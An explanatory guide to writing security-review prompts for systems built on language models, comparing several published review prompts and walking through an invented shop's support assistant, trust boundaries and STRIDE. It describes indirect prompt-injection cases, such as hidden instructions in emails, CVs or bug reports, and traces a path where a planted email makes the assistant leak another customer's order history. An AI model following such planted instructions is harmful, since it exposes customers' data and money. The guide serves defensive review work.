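# Security-review prompts for AI systems: trust boundaries, tool permissions and data exposure

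## What a security-review prompt is and what it looks at

A security-review prompt is a set of instructions for a language model on how to examine a system for security weaknesses and report them. Some of these prompts are for reviewing ordinary code, and others are for reviewing systems that contain a language model, such as a support chatbot. In the second case, the reviewing model is instructed to check where text from strangers can enter the system, what the system can do through its tools, and where private data can end up.

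These questions have become pressing because companies now connect models to mailboxes, databases and payment services. An agent is a model that chooses and carries out actions through such connections. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting agents. The new risks it lists include privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers they should not have, and gaps in accountability.

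### The system under review

The model is only one part of what a reviewer has to examine. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* makes this point and adds that familiar threats, such as stolen credentials, still apply to the rest of the system.

The application places a user's message after a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may add retrieved documents (passages that a search found in the company's files) and memory (notes from earlier conversations). The model then either answers or asks for a tool, a function such as querying a database or sending an email. Software outside the model runs the tool, usually with a credential (a password, key or token that another service accepts), and passes the result back. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes this as a loop of planning, selecting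 a tool, executing it and updating the stored state. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Logs record much of this process, and employees read them.

A review begins with an inventory of the system, because whether an output does harm depends on the system around it. The short checklist *AI and LLM security review* starts with the model, prompts, tools, retrieval sources, memory, logs, user roles and secrets, and also covers the classes of data the system handles. AI Engineer's *AI security*, a reference guide for developers, gives the example of a chatbot that mentions a salary, which may be harmless in one system but a breach in another where the figure comes from a colleague's actual record.

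### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can also end up running text as commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

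David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which can include both the developer's instructions and a stranger's document. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it may get an interview without ever having access to the system. Schwarz (2025) writes more broadly in *Unvalidated Trust* that conventional software executes exactly what its code states, whereas context and accumulated state shape how a model interprets its input.

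Developers can partly defend against attacks by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside text as data, or running a detector over incoming content. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but sees them as an attempt to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. AI Engineer says that a database parser enforces this separation, whereas marking text as data relies on the model to comply.

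The practical dispute is then about how much remaining risk a system can bear, which depends on its tools. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider may always be able to trick into acting on the outsider's behalf. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. David C bases this advice on how models work, and says only that prompt injection "may never" have a complete fix. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. This shows that attackers are trying to inject prompts through incoming email, but not that they have succeeded.

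### An invented support assistant

In the fictional example used below, an online shop runs a customer-support assistant. The assistant reads each incoming email, looks up the customer's record and replies. When needed, it also opens a ticket for the support staff or issues a refund. No employee approves the individual steps. The people involved are the customers, the support staff, and the engineers and contractors who read the assistant's logs.

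| Part | What it is or does | Credential | Data it holds or handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Runs on an outside provider's servers | Provider's API key | Full text of every prompt and answer |
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions | None | Refund rules, tone of replies |
| Help articles | Pages that a search adds to the prompt | Read-only search key | Public help pages, some internal staff notes |
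| Memory | Summaries of past conversations | Customer-database account | Earlier complaints and requests |
| `read_email` | Reads messages and attachments in the support inbox | Mailbox token | Text from anyone who writes in |
| `look_up_customer` | Finds a record by name, email address or order number | Customer-database account, which can read every record | Names, home addresses, order histories |
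| `open_ticket` | Creates a ticket for support staff | Ticket-system token | Summary of the problem, text of the email |
| `issue_refund` | Returns money to the customer's card | Payment-service key | Order numbers, amounts |
| `send_reply` | Sends email from the shop's support address | Mailbox token | Text of the reply |
| Logs | Record prompts, tool calls and results | Staff and contractor log-ins | Copies of most of the data above |

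The shop is invented, but similar products exist. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes a researcher who earned over $50,000 by testing AI customer-service chatbots for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Some of the chatbots could send email from the company's address.

### The vocabulary of a review

Most of the terms that reviewers use are older than language models, but "prompt injection" is new. It means text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a PDF sent to the shop with a hidden line telling the assistant to email out another customer's order history. AI Engineer observes that indirect injection is easier to overlook because the user's own request is legitimate, as when a support worker asks for a summary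 of that PDF.

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts of a system that should be trusted to different degrees, as when a stranger's email enters the assistant's prompt. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists conventional cases, such as the line between the public internet and a private network, and notes that data may need validation before it crosses a boundary, or may not be allowed to cross. Agents have another boundary where the model's output becomes a tool call. Dehghantanha recommends treating the model as an untrusted code generator and checking its output before anything runs. Schwarz points out that replies from outside services also re-enter the model and influence what it does next.

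Permission scope is the set of actions and resources that a tool or credential allows. A tool named `issue_refund` might cover a single order up to £50, or any order for any sum, and a reviewer can't tell which from the name alone. AI Engineer breaks scope down into operation, resource, tenant (which organisation's account, in a shared service), destination, duration and cumulative effect. On this view, "read-only" is a weak reassurance, since the tool may still be able to read everyone's records.

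Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. If Ms Khan writes to the shop about a late parcel, the assistant should be able to open only her record. The glossary entry *least privilege* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers both users and processes acting on their behalf, so the rule applies to agents without adjustment. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assessed a personal agent running on the OpenClaw software and found that least privilege and restrictions on network access reduced risk by limiting the damage from successful injections. This is a case study of one deployment, but it agrees with David C's advice to put firm limits in conventional software around the model.

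A data exposure path is a route by which private data can reach a person or data store that should not have it. Without any attacker, a customer's home address can pass from the database into the prompt, from the prompt into the logs, and from the logs to a contractor who is fixing an unrelated bug. Each copy has its own readers and deletion rules. The reply to the customer would not reveal the problem. AI Engineer notes that a provider, cache or log may have received the data even when the visible answer is harmless.

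The threat model combines these pieces into a description of what a system must protect, who might attack it, and how. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, requires a description of the system and its data flows, and a discussion of threats and responses to them. AWS also specifies a format for each threat, which must name a source, its prerequisites, an action, an impact and the affected assets. An entry for the shop could read: a stranger who can email the support address can plant instructions that make the assistant send out another customer's order history, which harms the confidentiality of customer records.

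### Chat, command and skill

Review prompts come in different forms, and the form determines what evidence the model has to work with.

The simplest security-review prompt is a questionnaire that someone pastes into a chat with a description of the system's architecture. The answer depends heavily on the quality of that description, because the model has no other information about the system. AWS asks builders to document data flows from request to response, their assumptions about user and model behavior, the main design decisions with reasons, and the business context, including the types of data involved. If the shop's description omits the contractors who read the logs, the answer will probably omit them too.

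A fluent answer can also hide a poor analysis. In *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling*, a post on the Shostack + Friends blog, threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack examines a model's response to a short, general prompt that asked for a defensive audit of some code. The response listed plausible flaws, including SQL injection and passwords in the source code, but Shostack called its threat model bad, and just credible enough to convince a non-expert. He objected that the response opened with assets and attackers, whereas he starts from four questions (what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, did we do a good job). Microsoft, however, puts assets in its first step, and W3C accepts any coherent framework. His stronger objection was that the list of assets mixed things worth stealing with methods of attack and consequences, which left developers little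 they could act on. The post covers one answer to one prompt, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The second form is a command that a developer runs on a code repository. Anthropic introduced one called `/security-review` for its coding assistant in *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* (2025). According to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, the developer opens the assistant in a project directory and types the command, and the model analyses the code and explains each concern it finds. A companion version runs automatically whenever someone proposes a change on GitHub, filters out likely false alarms and posts comments beside the affected lines. The advertised checks cover ordinary flaws such as SQL injection, faulty authentication and vulnerable dependencies.

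GitHub followed with a command of the same name. *Dedicated security review command now available in Copilot CLI* (GitHub, 2026) describes a scan of a developer's local changes across 11 categories, including prompt injection against code that uses a language model. The command scores each finding by severity and confidence. A month later, GitHub (2026) added it to the Copilot desktop app.

A command has an advantage over a chat because it works from the code itself instead of somebody's description of it. However, it covers only what is in the repository. In the shop's case, the limits on the payment key may exist only in the payment service's settings, so a review of the code would miss them.

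The third form is a skill, which Agent Skills' *What are skills* defines as a folder containing a file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. An agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then reads the full instructions when a task matches the description.

*Agentic Actions Auditor*, a skill from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reviews only automated jobs on GitHub that call an AI coding agent. The agent running the skill finds the files that define these jobs, picks out the steps that involve AI, and follows references to other files one level deep. It records who can trigger each job and what the AI may do, compares the results with nine known patterns of weakness, and writes a report without changing any files. Unlike a single pasted question, a skill can thus guide an agent through a long procedure in which each file it opens determines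 where it looks next.

### Runtime tests and rule-based scanners

All these forms are normally static reviews, which examine code, configuration and documents without running the system. A runtime test observes the system as it runs. The Trail of Bits skill explicitly separates the two. It excludes live testing of prompt injection, and its reports must flag any attack step that would occur only while the system is running.

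In the shop's case, a static review might find that `send_reply` accepts any address and that the text of incoming email reaches the model unchecked. A test is needed to find out whether a planted instruction would work. AI Engineer suggests placing a recognisable fake value in a synthetic private store and monitoring the only outside destination that the test permits. Sending hostile prompts to the model in isolation would not be enough, because it cannot show whether a permission check held, a tool ran or any data left the system. The review and the test work best in sequence. AWS uses the threats in its threat models to define the scope of later penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's consent.

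Rule-based scanners, like static reviews, can work without running the system, but they apply patterns written in advance. One kind searches for strings that look like passwords or keys. Another compares a project's dependencies with a list of versions with known flaws. These scanners are fast and always give the same result for the same input, whereas a language model may not. But no general pattern can determine whether a support assistant needs the power to refund £5,000, because the answer depends on the shop's business. GitHub, which offers both kinds of tool, describes its review command as a complement to its scanners, and Anthropic advises developers to keep their existing security practices and manual code reviews.

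## How a review prompt is written, part by part

Most review prompts have the same parts: a role for the model, the material to examine, an inventory, questions, rules on evidence, ratings, exclusions and a report format. Each part affects what the model looks for or leaves out. The three prompts compared here are the one-page checklist *AI and LLM security review*, which is the shortest; Anthropic's `/security-review` command, published in the file *security-review.md*; and Trail of Bits' skill for automated jobs on GitHub, which is the longest.

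| Part | Checklist skill | `/security-review` | Agentic Actions Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | None | Senior security engineer | None |
| Material | Whatever the user provides | The latest code changes, inserted in advance | Job files that the agent finds or downloads |
| Inventory | Model, tools, data, users, logs | Security patterns already in the code | AI steps, triggers, variables, permissions |
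| Questions | Seven risky areas | Five groups of ordinary code flaws | Nine patterns of weakness |
| Evidence | One column in a table | File, line and exploit scenario | Quoted lines and a path from attacker to agent |
| Severity | No scale | High, medium, low | High, medium, low, info |
| Confidence threshold | None | 8 out of 10 | None |
| Exclusions | None | 18 exclusions and 12 "precedents" | Five situations where the skill does not apply |
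| Report | Six-column table | List of findings | Summary, tables and findings |

### Role, material and inventory

Of the commands, only Anthropic's gives the model a role, that of a senior security engineer reporting what they would confidently raise in a code review. The security consultant Luke (2026), in *Leveling Up Secure Code Reviews with Claude Code*, chose a more aggressive role, in which the model helps people who imitate attackers and looks for bypasses and edge cases. Anthropic's role favours findings that are worth a colleague's time, while Luke's favours possible attacks. Neither prompt comes with a test of the role's effect.

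The command also has Anthropic's coding assistant insert the project's status, the names of the changed files, the list of commits and the diff (a line-by-line record of the changes) before the model starts. The permitted tools let the model read and search the rest of the repository, but not edit files. The model must report only problems that the change introduces, which could cause it to miss a danger in the support assistant. Suppose the payment key has allowed refunds of any size since launch, and an engineer now lets the assistant read attachments. The danger comes from the combination, but the model is instructed not to comment on existing concerns.

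The checklist contains no information about the system, so the user has to describe it. Luke does this with a section on the application's purpose, databases, user roles and folder locations. The description can introduce mistakes. When Luke reviewed a program called BloodHound, the model wrongly reported that the program used the Neo4j database, and Luke corrected the error. But Luke's description had listed Neo4j, so the model may have repeated it from there.

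After its inventory, the checklist lists five trust boundaries: where user text reaches the model, where retrieved documents reach the model, where the model's output goes to tools, where tool results reach the user, and where operators read the logs. The last would bring the shop's contractors into the review. However, the list does not explicitly include tool output returning to the model, which is how a stranger's email arrives through `read_email`.

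The Trail of Bits inventory is narrower and more exact. The agent looks for AI steps in a project's workflows (GitHub's name for automated jobs) by comparing each step with a list of five known AI products. It could miss any product not on the list.

### Questions and evidence

The checklist names areas to test, such as data theft from memory and leaked provider keys, without explaining how to recognise a problem. Anthropic's five groups cover unsafe input handling, faulty access checks, weak cryptography and exposed secrets, code execution, and data exposure. Oleksii Nikiforov, a software engineer who analysed the command on the blog nikiforovall in July 2026, estimated that this material takes up only about a fifth of the prompt. He thinks that share is right because models already know what SQL injection looks like.

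That argument is weaker for agents. None of Anthropic's five groups mentions the tools a model can call or the text that might steer it. Trail of Bits gives the agent a quick check for each pattern and a separate file with details. Its *Best practices* advises authors to supply guidance the model lacks and to explain why something is wrong.

The prompts also differ in the evidence they require. Anthropic requires a file, a line number and a description of how someone could exploit the flaw. Trail of Bits requires a numbered list of every step from an attacker's action, such as posting a bug report, to a specific consequence. This makes it harder to report a suspicious line of code without showing that an outsider can reach it.

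The checklist has one useful field that the longer prompts lack, in which the model must propose, for each finding, a test that would reveal the flaw if it came back. This matters for an agent because a new model or a reworded system prompt can change the agent's behaviour even if the reviewed code stays the same.

### How Anthropic's command filters findings

Severity measures how much harm a flaw could do, and confidence measures how likely it is to be real. Anthropic defines a high-severity flaw as one that is directly exploitable and leads to a data breach, an authentication bypass or an attacker running code. A medium-severity flaw has a significant impact but can be exploited only under specific conditions. The model should leave out low-severity findings.

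Trail of Bits bases a finding's severity on its context, including who can start the job and what secrets the job can reach. A dangerous setting rates only "low" or "info" if there is no route for an attacker's text.

Anthropic then filters by confidence, in three steps:

1. The main agent starts a sub-task, a separate run of the model with its own instructions, to search for possible flaws. This sub-task receives the whole prompt, including the exclusions.
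2. For each possible flaw, the main agent starts another sub-task to check whether it is a false alarm. These run in parallel. Each one reads the code, applies the exclusions and gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, without running anything.
3. The main agent drops every finding that scored below 8 and reports the rest.

Suppose the search finds an SQL injection in the shop's customer lookup and a way to get a refund twice under unusual conditions. If the checks score them 9 and 7, only the SQL injection appears in the report, even though scores from 7 to 10 mean "likely true vulnerability" on Anthropic's own scale. Nikiforov accepts such omissions so that people will read the report.

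Nikiforov argues for separate checks because a model reviewing its own findings tends to keep them, whereas a fresh run has no such bias. This is plausible, but Nikiforov presents it as a design lesson and does not measure the effect. A fixed cut-off is also easier to adjust than an instruction to keep the good findings, but it doesn't make the scores accurate, since each is still a model's estimate. The prompt also gives inconsistent thresholds, with more than 80% confidence required near the top and findings allowed from 0.7 upwards, on a scale of 0 to 1, later on.

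The filter is stricter than it first appears. The sub-task that searches for flaws also sees the exclusions, so it may never raise an excluded flaw. The final reply may contain only the report, so the developer gets no list of what the checks rejected.

### What the exclusions cost when the code is an agent

Nikiforov calculated that the instructions for filtering false alarms take up about 47% of the prompt's 10,708 characters. They include 18 exclusions (the last is numbered 17 because two share the number 16) and 12 precedents, which are rulings on doubtful cases. One precedent lets the model assume that a certain kind of long random identifier is unguessable. Nikiforov believes each exclusion began as a false alarm from an earlier version. The duplicate number is consistent with this but does not prove it.

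Luke found that asking a model to find vulnerabilities produced a long list of mostly false findings. A developer who gets such a list with every code change may stop reading it, so there is good reason to filter. Anthropic says it would rather miss some theoretical issues than flood the report with false positives.

Some exclusions also leave work to other tools. For example, the model should not report outdated third-party libraries, because teams manage those separately. This conflicts with Anthropic's launch announcement, which lists vulnerable dependencies among the command's checks. The shop should therefore keep a separate dependency scanner.

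The most important exclusion for AI systems is number 14, under which including user-controlled content in AI system prompts "is not a vulnerability". *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) makes the best case for it, arguing that developers should fix an application's architecture instead of relying on rules they hope the model will follow. The support assistant has to read strangers' emails to do its job, so a review that flagged every place where a customer's words enter a prompt would mostly describe how the product works. It is more useful to report that, after reading an email, the assistant can look up any customer and write to any address.

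Thacker puts the exceptions at about 5% of cases. One is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts. If an attacker can write instructions into the logs, the system may ignore a real attack, and restricting its tools would not help. Anthropic's list also excludes unsanitised user input in logs, so the command could miss both the attacker's input reaching the logs and the AI system reading it.

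GitHub's CodeQL, a rule-based code scanner, has a rule that conflicts with exclusion 14. The rule, *System prompt injection*, classes user input in a system prompt or tool description as an error, with a security severity of 7.8. The suggested fix is to move the input into a user message or accept only values from a fixed list. This is sensible, but if the shop already places emails in user messages, the rule will not flag them, and a planted instruction may still work.

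Software vendors do sometimes record such flaws as vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19 cases in which the model can't distinguish users' text from developers' instructions because of how the software builds prompts. In one from October 2026, a logged-in user of the coding platform GitLab could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially make it run unintended commands. This is compatible with Thacker's view, since the harm came from what the agent could do next.

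Exclusion 14 is therefore defensible if the review still reports the powers behind the prompt. Anthropic's other exclusions make that uncertain:

- **Missing hardening.** The model should report concrete vulnerabilities and not every absent precaution. But an agent's main protection against injection is a set of limits outside the model. If `send_reply` accepts any address, one reviewer might call this a concrete flaw and another a missing precaution.
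- **Missing audit logs.** A missing log rarely lets an attacker in. However, if the assistant issues a strange refund, the shop needs a record of the prompt and tool calls to learn whether the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.
- **Markdown files.** Markdown is a simple text format that programmers use for documentation, and Anthropic tells the model to ignore findings in such files. Agents often keep their instructions in the same format. If the shop stores its system prompt in a markdown file, an edit telling the assistant to quote full customer records could escape review.
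- **Rate limits.** In ordinary software, a missing limit on requests often means only that the service might slow down. For `issue_refund`, it could mean a thousand refunds overnight.

### The current command and the newer plugin

Anthropic still includes the command in its coding assistant. The command covers only changes on the developer's current branch, according to the current documentation page on Anthropic's security guidance plugin. The version that Nikiforov analysed in July 2026 has the same 18 exclusions and cut-off as the published file.

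Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, the guide that accompanies the file, explains how teams can copy the prompt into a project and edit it. The shop would have to add questions about agents and delete exclusion 14, because otherwise the sub-tasks that check for false alarms would still have an instruction to reject the answers. The guide also covers the automatic version for GitHub, which uses Claude Opus 4.1 by default. That model dates from August 2025, so teams should select a newer one.

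Anthropic has since released a more thorough plugin that can scan a whole repository. According to its documentation, *Claude Security*, agents normally map the code's architecture, search for flaws and independently check every finding before writing the report. The report lists what the scan covered and what it left out, so it is easier to judge than the command's bare list of findings. Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, and recommends regular scans.

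According to Nikiforov, the plugin has three verifiers examine each finding. One checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw, one assesses what harm it would do, and one checks whether existing defences stop it. They do not see each other's votes. Ordinary code counts the votes and keeps a finding only if all three verifiers respond and at least two vote that it is real. At the highest effort setting, a finding with only two votes in favour goes to a new panel.

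Each verifier first assumes that the finding is false. To accept it, the verifier must confirm a complete path from text that an attacker controls to a dangerous operation, with no effective defence in between. This standard may be hard to meet for flaws in agents, because one step in the path is the model following a planted instruction, and a verifier cannot confirm that step by reading code. The plugin's documentation does not state whether the plugin keeps exclusion 14.

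The plugin also accepts up to ten files of background about the system. These could describe the shop's payment settings, which a code review would otherwise miss. But Anthropic warns that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability. For example, the scan may dismiss a real problem with `issue_refund` because of an outdated note that refunds over £50 need approval. Anthropic is stricter in its security guidance plugin, which reviews code while its assistant writes it. Teams can add checks with their own rules, but a rule to ignore a type of flaw has no effect.

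### Excuses to reject, and reports with no findings

Anthropic gives the model reasons to discard findings. Trail of Bits gives it a list of "rationalizations to reject", which are common excuses for overlooking a flaw. The skill for GitHub jobs has four:

- Only trusted maintainers can start the job. In fact, some events let any outsider start it.
- The agent has a restricted list of tools. Even a harmless-looking command that prints text can reveal secrets.
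- The prompt contains no outside text. The text may arrive indirectly, through a variable.
- A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, prevents real damage. The sandbox may have unsafe settings, or the agent may be able to read secrets inside it.

Anthropic's precedents reduce false alarms, while Trail of Bits' list of excuses reduces missed flaws. A prompt can include both, as long as they do not contradict each other. Trail of Bits' house rules require every security skill to include such a list and a section on when not to use the skill.

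The skill for GitHub jobs rules out five uses. Trail of Bits' *Designing Workflow Skills* advises authors to name an alternative for each, as this skill does when it recommends general security tools for workflows without AI. This helps readers more than excluding a use without comment, because it shows which work still needs doing.

Trail of Bits also specifies what to write when the agent finds no flaws. The report must give the number of workflows and AI steps, list the workflows, and count each type of AI product before stating that there were no findings. Anthropic's command has no equivalent, so an empty report could mean that the code is clean, that the checks rejected every finding, or that the flaws belonged to an excluded class. Trail of Bits' format lets a developer notice if the agent found only two of a project's six workflows, though it doesn't prove that the agent examined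 each file properly.

### Opposite assumptions about the same workflow

Anthropic and Trail of Bits disagree most clearly about environment variables, the named values a program receives when it starts. Anthropic's precedent is to trust these values and to treat any attack that relies on controlling one as invalid. Anthropic reasons that an outsider can't normally change the settings of a secure server.

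A developer can write a GitHub workflow that copies the text of a new bug report into a variable for an AI agent to read. An outsider then controls the contents of a variable that the developer named. Trail of Bits describes this as the route reviewers most commonly miss, because the prompt itself looks safe.

Whether a variable should be trusted depends on the setting. A variable that holds the address of a shop's database is trusted, whereas one that holds a customer's message is not. A reviewer should therefore ask who wrote the contents, not only who set the variable.

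Anthropic and Trail of Bits differ in degree about workflows. Anthropic tells the model that most flaws in GitHub workflows are not exploitable in practice and that it should report one only if it has a very specific attack path. Trail of Bits starts with the events that let outsiders supply text. OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance, supports this starting point for coding agents in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which lists bug reports and descriptions of proposed changes as places where attackers can hide instructions.

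Suppose the shop adds a workflow in which an AI agent reads each new bug report through a variable and can edit the code. Trail of Bits' skill should flag it, probably as high severity. Anthropic's command might treat the job as one that outsiders can start, but it could still dismiss the finding under the precedent on variables, and possibly under exclusion 14, so a clean result from the command would not be good evidence that this workflow is safe.

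### A review prompt for the support assistant

The prompt below is for the invented shop. Its evidence rules and its way of reporting an empty result come from Trail of Bits, and its test for each finding comes from the *AI and LLM security review* checklist. Its confidence levels come from Luke, who distinguishes between direct evidence, conclusions that depend on unseen code, and speculation. Trail of Bits also recommends numbered steps, each with a clear end, on the grounds that models do not reliably infer an order from prose. Nobody has measured how many flaws this prompt finds, so the shop should first try it on a copy of the system with known flaws.

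| Instruction to the model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Review this customer-support assistant for security flaws. Do not edit files or call its tools. | Defines the job and prevents the review from sending a real email or refund. |
| 2. Use the architecture description, code, system prompt, tool definitions, credential settings and log settings. List anything missing. | Covers settings outside the code, such as limits on the payment key, and discourages guessing. |
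| 3. List each part of the system, its credential, the data it handles and everyone who can read that data. Do not continue until every tool has an entry. | Brings the contractors into the review and gives this step a clear end. |
| 4. Treat emails, attachments, text in customer records and saved memory as untrusted, even when a file or variable carries them. | Judges text by who wrote it, not by where the system stores it. |
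| 5. For each place where untrusted text reaches the model, list the tools it can call next and the worst result. | Connects a possible injection to its consequences. |
| 6. For each tool, compare what its credential allows with what the task needs. | Should reveal that `look_up_customer` can read every record. |
| 7. For each kind of private data, list every copy and who can read it. | Finds leaks that need no attacker. |
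| 8. For each finding, cite a file and line or a setting. Trace the path from a person's first action to the harm, and mark steps that only a live test can confirm. | Makes findings checkable and separates facts about the code from predictions about the model. |
| 9. Rate severity. High: an outsider can obtain another customer's data or the shop's money. Medium: this also needs a mistake or a second flaw, or staff can see data they do not need. Low: anything else. | Ties the ratings to harms that matter to this shop. |
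| 10. Rate confidence as direct evidence, dependent on something unseen, or speculative. List speculative findings separately. | Keeps the main list short without deleting uncertain findings. |
| 11. Leave outdated libraries and code style to other tools. Report untrusted text in a prompt only with the tool, data or decision it puts at risk. | Reduces false alarms while keeping injections that matter. |
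| 12. Do not dismiss a finding because only staff read the logs, a tool is read-only or the system prompt forbids the action. | Rejects excuses that are likely to come up in this system. |
| 13. For each finding, give a fix and a test that would show the flaw returning. If there are no findings, still list what you examined and what you could not. | Helps engineers act on the report and explains an empty result. |

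For the tool that sends replies, a finding could give this path:

1. A stranger emails the support address with hidden instructions.
2. `read_email` returns the message, and the application adds it to the prompt.
3. The model follows the instructions and looks up Ms Khan's record. Only a live test can confirm this step.
4. `send_reply` accepts the stranger's address and sends out Ms Khan's order history.

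The severity is high. There is direct evidence that both tools lack limits, but a test is needed to show whether the assistant would follow the instructions. One fix is to let the assistant open only the verified sender's record. An engineer can check that the flaw has not returned by sending a similar email to a test copy of the system with invented customers and confirming that none of their data leaves the system.

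## Finding where untrusted text reaches the model

The review prompt for the support assistant has the reviewing model list every tool that untrusted text could set off. That requires a map of where text enters the system, who wrote it and what happens once the model has read it. A reviewer can draw one up in four steps:

1. List every input, including files and messages that software passes along without anyone looking at them.
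2. Record who can write to each input.
3. Follow the text into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it produces an answer.
4. Follow the model's output to whatever acts on it, such as a tool, another program or a person.

The procedure is a form of taint analysis, an old technique for checking ordinary software. An analyst marks data from an untrusted source (a place where data enters), then looks for any sink (a place where data takes effect) that the marked data can reach without being checked.

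In this first step, reviewers can easily miss untrusted text because some inputs don't look like inputs. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) examines MCP, a common standard by which servers offer tools and data to agents. One threat it covers is a configuration file hidden in a code repository. When a developer opens the project, the editor loads the file and connects to an attacker's server. A reviewer who listed only users' messages would miss this file.

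For the second step, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes standard labels. The system prompt is trusted, retrieved documents are semi-trusted, and user input and tool results are untrusted, unless the tool is known to be safe. A tool call breaks the rules if its arguments trace back to untrusted text that no check has cleaned. The scheme is a design sketch that nobody has yet tested on a working agent. The labels are a reasonable start, but a single channel can carry text from several people. For example, `look_up_customer` might pass as a safe tool because it reads the shop's own database, yet customers type their own names and addresses into that database. A reviewer who records who wrote the text, as well as the channel it came through, will notice that some of it is untrusted.

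The third step is harder with a model than with ordinary software, where an analyst can follow a value from one variable to the next. A model draws on its whole context at once, so nobody can reliably tell which sentence of an email led to which argument of a tool call. A cautious reviewer assumes that once untrusted text is in the context, it may have influenced everything the model produces afterwards.

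In the fourth step, the reviewer will often find familiar flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites studies in which text from a model triggered SQL injection, command injection and similar flaws in the software that received it. If `look_up_customer` builds its database query by pasting in whatever name the model supplies, a stranger could attack the database by email. Parameterised queries would prevent this attack, though not prompt injection itself. The scanner described in *Agent Audit* (2026) treats a model's answer as untrusted, like a web request, and checks whether it reaches a function that runs commands or queries a database. However, it follows the data only within a single function.

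### Three boundaries and what crosses them

*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) proposes three trust boundaries for sorting these crossings. The paper surveys agents that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, but most other agents have the same boundaries.

The model boundary lies between the underlying model and the software built around it. Poisoned training data and malicious model updates cross this boundary. The shop rents its model from an outside provider, so it can record this dependency but can't inspect it.

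The context boundary separates the developer's instructions from everything that arrives while the agent runs, including user messages, retrieved documents, memory and observations of other systems. Prompt injection crosses this boundary. T Y and Nath consider an attacker here the most realistic kind for the agents in their survey, because the system under attack supplies much of what the agent reads. The support assistant is in a similar position because its job is to read strangers' emails.

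The execution boundary is where the model's text turns into action, through tool calls, commands and messages to other agents. A malicious tool can attack here directly, but an injected instruction must also cross this boundary to issue a refund, for example. One attack can therefore appear at two boundaries, and a reviewer should record both. The survey's definitions place prompt injection at the context boundary, but its overview of attack categories places it at the model boundary.

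Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, draw the boundaries differently, using eight for a healthcare assistant and treating every flow across one as a possible attack route. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a related healthcare study, lists the eight, including separate ones for the user, the software that coordinates tasks, outside resources and data logging. It assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. This keeps the analysis manageable but makes it depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundaries. If the shop put the assistant and its memory inside one boundary, the review would skip a false note planted in memory through an email.

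In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the code of the OpenClaw agent software. For each boundary, they asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the transition. These questions are a better safeguard than any particular number of boundaries, and engineers can use the last answer to find the relevant code.

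### STRIDE and data flow diagrams

Reviewers often record these crossings in a data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* lists four standard elements: processes, data stores, data flows and interactors, which are people or systems outside the system under review. Threat modellers add trust boundaries to these. In the shop's diagram, the customer and the payment service would be interactors, the assistant would be a process, and the customer database and logs would be data stores, with arrows showing the flows between them.

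STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat to look for in such a diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s. The definitions below follow Microsoft's, and the examples are for the shop.

| Category | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger writes to the shop as Ms Khan |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An email plants a false note in the assistant's memory |
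| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the logs don't show which email led to it |
| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people who should not have it | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Someone sends thousands of long attachments and uses up the model budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers without permission | Someone who can only send email makes the assistant issue a refund |

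In the usual method, STRIDE per element, reviewers check which of the six threats apply to each element of the diagram. Microsoft's *STRIDE chart* (2007) says the company used to have people brainstorm threats from a diagram, and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. In its current guidance, Microsoft recommends the list especially to novices, but warns that using it may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker would reveal.

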